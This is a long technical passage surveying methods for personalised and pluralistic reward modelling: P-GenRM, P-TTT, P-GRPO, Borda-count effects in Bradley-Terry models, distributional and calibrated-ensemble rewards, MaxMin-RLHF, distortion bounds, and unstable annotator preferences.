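A single summary of a user can average over their different situations, just as a numerical profile can. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the reward model write a new persona for each request. The model uses the user's past preference pairs and any stated preferences to infer what they are likely to want for that request. It turns this into weighted criteria and scores each response against them.

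P-GenRM's training has three stages. It first learns to imitate examples of the whole process that OpenAI's o3 wrote and that passed a filter. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 when it scores the user's chosen response higher, and up to 0.5 more if an LLM judge finds that its evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. This extra reward teaches it to infer such preferences when the user hasn't stated them. The last stage adds more difficult pairs and rewards only the correct choice. For the version based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Arena was 66.8% after imitation, 71.1% after reinforcement learning and 72.7% at the end.

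P-GenRM generates its judgments as text, so it can score the same response several times and average the results. It can also score the response using the histories of similar users, which it finds by clustering the inferred preferences into 50 groups. The final score adds the average over the user's own criteria to the average over the similar users' criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared these versions with other methods on the data that Ryan and colleagues had assembled, using the 8-billion-parameter model throughout.

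| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| LLM judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| VPL (learned profile) | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Shared reward, trained on these populations | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| The same with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 own sets of criteria and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

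A shared reward model that fits the population well is hard to beat. It did better than VPL and the personalised LLM judge, and adding SynthesizeMe changed its accuracy by no more than the margin of error. P-GenRM beat the shared model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Part of that gain may come from learning to judge as o3 does or from reasoning before scoring, either of which could help without any user history.

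A version that used only the histories of eight similar users provides better evidence for personal taste. Its accuracy was 66.9% on Arena and 57.7% on PRISM, so using a user's own history gave accuracy about 6 to 8 points higher than using other people's. Some of the gap on PRISM may reflect subject matter, because participants often judged several pairs on the same topic, as Ryan and colleagues point out. Adding similar users helped little once the model had enough attempts with the user's own history. With 32 sets of the user's own criteria and no similar users, accuracy was 75.6% on Arena and 67.7% on PRISM, within the margin of error of the best result.

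Asking users what they want is a simple alternative to inferring it. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, o3's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.2% when it was given the participant's written requirements for the model's output. With a persona inferred by the model instead, accuracy was 64.0%. Combining the persona, the written requirements and the participant's own ratings of what matters in a response raised accuracy to 66.2%.

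### Swapping the labels in the history

A personalised reward model should predict opposite choices for two people with opposite histories. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with past pairs in their prompts do this. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, to predict simulated users' choices from four past pairs. For correct predictions, they then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of the past pairs and left the responses unchanged. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would make the opposite choice on the new pair.

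A model that had inferred the user's taste from the labels would therefore change its prediction every time. On average, the models changed only 14.05% of their initially correct predictions.

The models did use the history. On data with two opposed types of user, adding past pairs raised the Qwen model's accuracy on its training examples from 48.44% to 97.06%. If the history matters that much but the direction of the choices has little effect, the models must mainly be using the text of the past prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that they rely on shortcuts such as which questions the user asked before.

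The same model probably memorised its training examples, since its accuracy on new pairs was only 53.33%. Each training example came with its own random selection of past pairs, so the model could have used that text to identify the example and recall the right label. Swapping the labels leaves most of the text unchanged, so the example would still be identifiable, but memorised examples don't help with a new pair.

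A model with an accuracy near 50% has barely learned to personalise, and many of its correct predictions are due to chance. The low rate of changed predictions partly reflects the same failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may be limited, because instructions to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The instructions raised the rate from 6.83% to 8.98% on one dataset and lowered it from 20.82% to 8.17% on another. But Wang and colleagues tested them only on the Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter judge that improved with past pairs in its prompt may use the labels better, and swapping the labels would be an easy way to check.

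### Writing past choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, P-TTT, includes the direction of each choice in the calculation. It is a form of test-time training, in which a few of a model's weights are adjusted while it processes an input. P-TTT adjusts an existing weight matrix in the network, W. An internal vector k, called the key, represents a complete response to a prompt. W turns this key into an output, Wk, that feeds into the reward.

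Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the keys of the chosen and rejected responses in a past pair. Let v be a direction that the model derives from the weights of its final reward calculation, so that outputs further along v tend to earn more reward. P-TTT takes one step of size η to reduce the loss

v·(Wk⁻) − v·(Wk⁺),

which is low when the chosen response's output lies further along v than the rejected one's. The slope of this loss with respect to W is −v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ, so a step downhill gives

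W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

The formula is short enough to apply directly, without the usual backward pass through the network. After all the past pairs, the total change in W is ηv Σ(kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)ᵀ. For a new response with key k, the output therefore changes by

(change in W)k = ηv Σ(kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)·k.

The dot product of two keys measures how similar they are. Each past pair therefore raises the new response's score to the extent that the new response resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of the pair's contribution.

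Suppose a user has judged two pairs, and the shared model now favours a new long answer over a new short one by 0.4.

| Similarity to | New short answer | New long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, chosen response | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pair 1, rejected response | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pair 2, chosen response | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pair 2, rejected response | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total vote | +0.7 | −0.7 |

With η = 0.5, and with each unit along v worth one unit of reward, the short answer gains 0.35 and the long one loses 0.35, so the short answer leads by 0.3. If the labels are swapped, the adjustment reverses and the long answer leads by 1.1.

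When a single layer is adjusted, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the adjustment, but the prediction changes only if the adjustment is larger than the shared model's original gap. If the shared model had favoured the short answer by 2, neither set of labels would have changed the result. This helps explain why P-TTT changed only 77.81% of its correct predictions in the label-swapping test. Some of the tests also swapped only part of the history, and P-TTT adjusts one layer in every six, so the reversal may not be exact.

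Before deployment, the developer trains the whole model to predict held-out choices after these updates. This should make the similarity between its keys reflect taste as well as subject matter. The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5 0.5B on three sets of simulated users. MRM, another recent method, fine-tunes a small set of weights for each user.

| Method | Two user types | Four user types | 120 users with mixed tastes |
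|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| PLUS | 51.76% | 58.86% | 50.65% |
| VPL | 50.16% | 57.73% | 50.07% |
| MRM | 69.55% | 59.40% | 58.23% |
| P-TTT | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

P-TTT's largest lead over the best alternative was 5.85 points, with two user types. Results with Llama 3.2 1B were similar, at 74.48%, 64.60% and 62.50%. P-TTT was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the pairs in the prompt, because the model doesn't have to process the history each time it scores a response. It was at least six times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

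PLUS and VPL did much better in their own developers' tests than here. VPL's original result with two user types was about as good as P-TTT's, although VPL's developers used different base models and eight past choices. Small models and short histories may disadvantage some methods. Like the layer that Sun and colleagues analysed, P-TTT adds up its votes linearly, so it may misjudge the strength of unusual tastes even when it gets their direction right.

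### From a personal reward to a response

The simplest way to use a personalised reward is best-of-N selection, which shows the user the highest-scoring of N responses, as with factor models. The policy needs no further training, but the method can only select from what the policy writes. If 5% of its answers are as short as the user would like, the chance of getting at least one such answer is 34% with 8 attempts and 87% with 40. The compute needed to generate responses rises in proportion to N.

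Another approach prepares several policies in advance and mixes their weights. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from one model, fine-tunes copies of it on different rewards and then averages their parameters. Jang, Kim and colleagues applied this to personal preferences in *Personalized Soups* (2023), training a model for each preference and merging those that a user wants. A user who wants mostly brevity and some friendliness could receive

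W_user = 0.7 × W_brief + 0.3 × W_friendly.

With two opposite options on each of ten dimensions, a developer would need to train 20 models, one for each option, instead of 1,024, one for each combination. However, the developer must choose the dimensions beforehand, so no model represents a preference that nobody anticipated. Averaging the models' weights also may not produce a model that behaves like an average of them, although averaging works better when they all started from the same model.

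Developers can also train one policy on personalised rewards so that it writes in the right style at the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with P-GenRM, and it outperformed 70-billion-parameter models in their tests. One of their training methods was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and each response gets an advantage

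A = (reward − mean reward of these responses) / (their standard deviation).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO calculates advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the current responses' rewards. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this favours common preferences over rare ones. Their version, P-GRPO, sorts users into preference groups and instead uses a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards each group has received.

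Suppose rewards for one group of users have averaged 0.3 so far, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy writes four responses for a member of that group.

| Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1.34 | +1.0 |
| 0.42 | −0.45 | +1.2 |
| 0.44 | +0.45 | +1.4 |
| 0.46 | +1.34 | +1.6 |

The two advantages are related by

A_P-GRPO = (σ_now / σ_group) × A_GRPO + (μ_now − μ_group) / σ_group,

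where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the current responses or of the group's past rewards. Here this is 0.22 × A_GRPO + 1.3. GRPO stretches every set of rewards to the same scale, so differences of 0.02 count fully even if they are noise. P-GRPO shrinks them because they are small by this group's standards, and adds 1.3 to all four because they beat what the group usually gets. The drawback is that even the worst of the four receives a positive signal, and an easy prompt may be the only reason for the high scores.

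Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias with pass-or-fail rewards. Under GRPO, groups with pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50% receive signals with average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, respectively. P-GRPO's formula gives the same figures, so this example doesn't show that it treats the groups more equally.

The experiments are better evidence, though their tasks only loosely resemble styling a chatbot's responses. When predicting which film a user would watch next, P-GRPO raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 12.5 to 11.3 points. VPL reached nearly the same accuracy, 75.3%, but with a gap of 23.2 points. In a test closer to style, the policy wrote song reviews in the manner of seven invented people, including a 13-year-old pop fan and a 65-year-old urban planner. A standard measure of word overlap with the reference reviews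 rose from 0.608 to 0.627. In the film task, P-GRPO's advantage disappeared when the researchers assigned users to groups at random.

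## The view that disagreement should be kept and aggregated openly

A personalised reward model doesn't help when the developer knows nothing about the user, or when many readers see the same text, such as a help page or a summary at the top of search results. Someone then has to pick one style for people who want different ones. Supporters of this view want the developer to keep the disagreement in the data, choose a rule for combining the votes, and disclose it.

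Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that variation between annotators should be preserved as an end in itself (the meaning of *Selbstzweck*). They concede that this variation is hard to tell from mistakes in practice. They ask the makers of preference data to publish each annotator's votes and to recruit annotators who reflect the target population. Where only one outcome is possible, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote but also record dissenting opinions.

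A more practical argument is that developers who turn several people's votes into a single number necessarily use some rule to combine them, whether or not anyone thought about it. *Hidden Consensus* cites work in which who the annotators were, how their disagreements were handled and which rating scale they used could each change how the trained model behaved. The result also depends on who votes. If 60% of paid annotators prefer one style to another, most of the people who use the product might still prefer the other.

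### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model, the kind used in standard training, ranks responses by their Borda count when it is fitted to the choices of people who disagree. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point from that voter for every candidate ranked below it.

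Suppose annotators compare a bare answer, a short explanation and a full tutorial. Sixty percent rank the bare answer first, the explanation second and the tutorial last. The other 40% rank the explanation first, the tutorial second and the bare answer last.

| Response | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Short explanation | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
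| Tutorial | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The explanation gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators prefer the bare answer to it. This is because all annotators prefer the explanation to the tutorial, while only 60% prefer the bare answer to the tutorial.

The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the rewards satisfy this equation for every response a:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a over c),

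where both sums run over the other responses c. The left side is the number of rivals that the model expects a to beat in an average vote. The right side is the number that it really beats, which is its Borda count. A response with more wins therefore needs a higher reward. In the example, the explanation ends up about 0.3 above the bare answer, so the model predicts that 58% of people would choose it over the bare answer. In fact only 40% do. With a single pair of responses, the fitted model reproduces the split exactly, but here no set of three rewards can reproduce all three splits at once.

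The theorem assumes that annotators see every pair equally often. If they compare the bare answer with the explanation more than twice as often as they compare either one with the tutorial, the bare answer gets the higher reward instead. It would also win if there were no tutorial. The winning style can therefore depend on how often the model produced a third style that hardly anyone wants.

Voters can also benefit from voting tactically in a Borda election, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretend to like the explanation least, its average falls to 0.8, the tutorial's rises to 1.0, and the bare answer wins with 1.2. The result would change even if only a little over a third of that group did this. Paid annotators have little reason to, since they will probably never use the model, but people who rate answers in a product they use every day might.

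### What comparisons leave out

The Borda winner may still be a good choice, because the explanation is nobody's last choice and a committee might well have settled on it. Whether it is the best on average depends on how much people care, which a plain vote does not record.

Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. The 60% get 1 from the bare answer, while the 40% get 0 from it and 1 from the explanation, so the bare answer averages 0.60. If the 60% get 0.9 from the explanation, the explanation averages 0.94 and is better. If they get only 0.2 from it, it averages 0.52 and is worse. The votes are the same in both cases if people always choose what they like better. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always rank answers correctly by average satisfaction from such votes, however many it has.

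They also found that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently, the Borda order matches the order of average satisfaction. The two orders can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, so most students have slightly less to read, but a few may lose their chance to pay for college. The same could happen to definitions of technical terms, which mildly irritate experts but are essential for beginners.

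Borda counts give little weight to extreme preferences because they record only where each person ranks a response. This hurts the students who need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a few people with very intense preferences.

### Predicting a spread of scores

If a single number hides the split, a reward model can predict the split too. A distributional reward model outputs a spread of scores for each response, meant to represent how different people would rate it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two forms. One predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. The other predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and sets the chance that a person chooses A over B at

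Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability much as the logistic function does. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, 92% of people choose A. If both are 2, only 64% do.

A developer can use the spread of predicted scores cautiously, by choosing responses whose low scores are still acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on combined data from annotators told to reward helpfulness and annotators told to reward harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model that judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores did so 13.4% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. For style, the same rule would favour answers that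 few people strongly dislike.

Ordinary choices don't determine both numbers in the mean-and-variance form. A gap of 0.25 with standard deviations of 0.5 also gives 64%, so the same result could reflect either mild general indifference or strong opposed tastes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that such models are not identifiable from preferences alone, but that two additional anchors make them identifiable.

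Zhang and colleagues, who had released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, used the strength of each vote instead. Their model predicts a bell curve for the difference between two responses. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They train the model so that its predicted share of each label matches the annotators' votes. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.3, 90% of annotators should report a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should, and 23% should significantly prefer each response. A simple count of which response each annotator preferred would show 50/50 in both cases.

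Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. They scored all their models on accuracy and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is how often a model gives the higher reward to the response that an annotator chose. AUROC measures how well a model identifies pairs on which annotators are sharply divided. It is the chance that the model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agree, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Ordinary reward models have no measure of spread, so the researchers treated a small reward gap as a sign of division.

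| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
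| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Keeping every vote did not help the Bradley-Terry model identify pairs on which people disagreed, so the single score is a problem as well as the majority label. The model's AUROC was slightly worse than guessing, probably because it should also predict a small gap in scores when everybody finds two responses equally good. The new mean-variance model was as accurate as the standard one and better at identifying divided pairs.

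An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. If the scores of divided and agreed pairs both follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs catches only a third of the divided ones. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply divided, so only about one in six flagged pairs would be sharply divided. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to show to more annotators, but too unreliable for deciding how to answer a particular request.

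A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the curve centres on 3, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement often forms separate clusters. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and does so more often on examples where people disagree more.

### LLM judges on divided pairs

LLM judges used for evaluation also tend to name a winner when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of the pairs on which they agreed. It recognised some ties, naming a winner for only 42.6% of the pairs that most annotators had called equal. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often for divided pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%).

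Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call divided pairs a tie. That seems too strict when annotators split three to one, since naming the majority's choice is reasonable. Their objection to picking a winner is more convincing when the judge favours one policy over another that is just as defensible. They had an LLM judge score responses to ambiguous prompts, and answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while clarifying questions averaged 6.94. Such answers are usually longer, so some of the difference may come from the judge's familiar preference for length.

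They then used their model of ratings to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots, and read the top 50. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. Eight of the 50 prompts were ambiguous. A model asked for clarification in six of these and lost in five. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the benchmark from penalising a legitimate policy, but it would leave nothing to measure how models handle requests that divide people.

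### Several reward models that match the votes

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small weighted collection. Each reward model in the collection gives a definite verdict on every pair. The collection is pairwise calibrated if the total weight of the models that prefer A to B equals the share of annotators who do. Its error is the average of

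(weight preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)².

In the three-answer example, two reward models are enough to match the split on every pair. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the answers as the majority does, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them as the minority does. The best single model that always agrees with the majority is off by 0.4 on two of the three pairs, so its average squared error is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0) / 3 = 0.107.

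Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed depends on the error the developer will accept and not on the number of annotators. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of models that guarantees it. They also proved that discarding the most eccentric models does limited damage. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one step by step:

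1. Train a reward model on the shares of votes, such as 60/40, instead of on majority labels.
2. Calculate how far the collection's verdicts still are from the votes on each pair.
3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors.
4. Add it, readjust all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

If the first model favors the bare answer, the collection overstates support for that answer by 40 points, so the next model learns to prefer the explanation.

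The method needs no information about who cast which vote. Halpern and colleagues regard this as an advantage over sorting people into groups, since people who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and one person's preferences shift with context. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four reward models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single model of this kind could, and improvement levelled off at about six. The models trained on MultiPref ranked the same responses differently, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from −0.33 to 0.69.

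The comparison is less demanding than it sounds because the single model must pick one response outright in each pair, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60/40 split. The result shows that a few definite viewpoints describe the votes better than one does, but not that they predict the votes better than an ordinary reward model's probabilities.

Matching the votes also reproduces their errors. If everyone prefers A but 20% of votes are slips, a calibrated collection gives a weight of 0.2 to models that rank B above A. The viewpoints it finds also may not be ones that anybody holds. Suppose all three pairs in the example split 50/50. The short explanation might be everyone's second choice, with the bare answer and the tutorial each first for half of the people, or it might be first for half and last for the other half. Both cases produce the same votes on pairs, but the short explanation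 is a safe compromise only in the first.

### Keeping one reward but softening it

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, make a smaller change that fits into existing training. They keep a single reward and add a margin m to the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin depends on how evenly people split. If k of n people prefer one response, it is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2),

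which is 1 for a vote of 10 to 0, 0.2 for 6 to 4, and 0 for 5 to 5. A larger margin means that the reward gap has to be larger to achieve the same loss, so training pushes agreed pairs further apart than contested ones. In policy training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, a gap of 1 leaves one chance in 22,000 of seeing the other answer, while a gap of 0.2 leaves 12%.

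Most preference data have one vote per pair, so Padmakumar and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to generate ten votes for each. For 150 test pairs, three annotators estimated how ten people would split their votes. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement is small for a sample of 106 prompts, and both the predictions and the annotators' estimates are guesses about a population that nobody polled. Padmakumar and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences.

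### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer who is free to choose the aggregation rule may decide that a larger group's preferences shouldn't automatically prevail. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) borrows a principle from egalitarian ethics and maximises the reward of whichever group currently does worst. The method first sorts annotators into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retraining each model on its own group, and repeating. Then, at each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the policy for that group.

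In one experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A second experiment used GPT-4 to imitate two groups with different preferences, and varied the groups' sizes. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

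| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When one group outnumbered the other two to one, the reward model was useless for the minority. The policies differed less than the reward models. With GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences, the new method's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. Answers from a policy trained with a single reward model, fitted to equal numbers from both groups, won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The test had only 50 prompts, so even the 8-point difference for the second group could be due to chance.

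The film reviews are an easy case because a review can be both cheerful and brief. When tastes directly conflict, as when one group wants two sentences and another wants two pages, protecting the worst-served group usually means a compromise that is nobody's favourite. The rule also gives a group of ten people as much say as a group of ten thousand if the ten are harder to please. And it has to compare rewards between groups, although the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between rewards within each group. Which group counts as the worst served can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant, so choosing a common scale for the groups is also part of the voting rule.

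### How much average welfare can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly a policy can serve people on average when training sees only their comparisons. Each user in their model gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and chooses A over B with probability

σ(c × (u(A) − u(B))),

where c measures how reliably people choose what they like better. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half of what was possible.

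Randomness in people's choices helps here because it reveals how much they care. In the example of the bare answer and the explanation, suppose c = 4.6, which means a person picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time. If the 60% who prefer the bare answer like the explanation nearly as much (0.9 against 1), they often choose the explanation, and the bare answer gets only 37% of all votes. If they value the explanation at only 0.2, they almost always choose the bare answer, which gets 59%. In both cases, the response with the higher average now wins the majority of votes.

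The signal is imperfect because the logistic curve flattens. Suppose 19% of users can follow only a version in plain language, which gives them 1 while every other version gives them 0. The remaining 81% get 0 from the plain version and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison then comes out at about 50/50, so the votes contain no hint that the plain version is special. Yet its average utility is 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of the others. From a construction like this, Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

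(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

which is 2.34 at c = 4.6. At worst, in other words, users get 43% of the possible average.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It uses no reward and looks for a policy whose answers would not lose an average vote to those of any other permitted policy. RLHF does worse. Without a KL penalty, its worst case at c = 4.6 is above 2.34 and at most about 5.5. With the penalty, the worst case can grow exponentially with c, because the fitted rewards are most accurate for the pairs that annotators compare most often, and the penalty can force the policy to choose between responses that they rarely compared. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the link with Borda counts no longer holds and the loss has no upper limit. These results also apply to direct preference optimisation and to Arena's leaderboard, which uses the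 same kind of fit and shows visitors new and highly ranked models more often than others.

These worst cases were built to make the methods fail and don't measure what happens in practice. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to how developers often work. The guarantee for Nash learning also weakens as people become more consistent. If the 60% always choose the bare answer, Nash learning always gives it, for an average of 0.60, even when the explanation would have averaged 0.94.

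### From a divided population to one user

All these rules decide what a population should get, but each request comes from one user, and knowing that people split 60/40 over a style isn't enough to tell which side that user is on. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a calibrated collection of policies. A system can show or merge the answers of several policies, use the user's stated preference to pick one, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps variety in the output, which is valuable for stories and images, but it is a poor choice for everyday answers. If 60% of users want the short version and the system gives it at random 60% of the time, answers match users' preferences 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Always giving the short version would satisfy 60%. Random choice gives the minority its preferred version 40% of the time, but the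 style of every user's answers then changes from one request to the next.

Showing several answers makes everyone read more, and letting the user pick requires the personal information that this approach was meant to avoid. But knowing how preferences are split helps a developer decide when these measures are worthwhile and when one style will suit nearly everyone.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show that when users split evenly between two responses and get nothing from the one they don't want, any fixed mixture of the two gives half the average benefit of a policy tailored to each user's type. Their method, an extension of Nash learning, uses what the developer already knows about an account to place each user in one or more overlapping groups. It learns from one comparison per user and aims to do well for every group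 at once.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups defined by age, expertise and similar traits, and measured distortion for the group that fared worst. Distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns from everyone's votes together. Serving a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-off group did worse under ordinary Nash learning than under random choice. In a second test, closer to style, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas, who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style, and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with groups and 1.36 without.

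The personas were invented, and the researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed. The gain depends entirely on whether group membership predicts taste. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that when it doesn't, no method that uses group membership can guarantee more than a method that treats everybody alike.

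## Are the recorded preferences stable enough to learn?

The methods described so far differ in whose preferences they count and in which situations, but they all treat a vote as a record of a preference. On the fifth view of disagreement, many votes record a judgment that the annotator improvised, or no judgment at all. No profile, context or voting rule can recover what people want from such votes, because the annotators had no settled preference when they voted.

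### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have also met this problem. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

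Psychologists later found that people who do care about a question often form their preference while answering it, from whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences can change with how the question is asked. For example, people sometimes choose A over B when they have to pick one, but rate B higher when they score both.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to preference data. It sorts annotators' responses into four types and suggests a different treatment for each.

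- Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference and responds because the task requires it. The developer should discard the response or give it less weight.
- Constructed preference: the annotator weighs real considerations, but the moment decides which of them wins. The developer should improve the question and interpret the response cautiously.
- Measurement artifact: the task failed, for instance because the annotator misread it. The developer should fix the task or screen the annotators.
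- Genuine preference: the response would hold up on another day and under another wording. The developer can train on it, and methods for diverse tastes apply.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have genuine preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they worry more about ambiguous tasks and questions of value. A choice between two competent answers of different lengths falls between these cases, because anyone can notice that an answer is long, but few people have considered how long they want, for example, an explanation of antibiotics to be.

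A consistent annotator can also misunderstand what the developer is asking. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may give the same answers every time, so repeating the task would not reveal the misunderstanding.

### One answer, several scores

To look for unstable judgments, researchers need to know who made each one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating by its 1,500 participants to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile.

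Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one participant had rated two nearly identical items. In 136 of them (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, which they counted as inconsistent. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers examined 44 of the inconsistent cases, in which the prompt, the response and the model were the same both times. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

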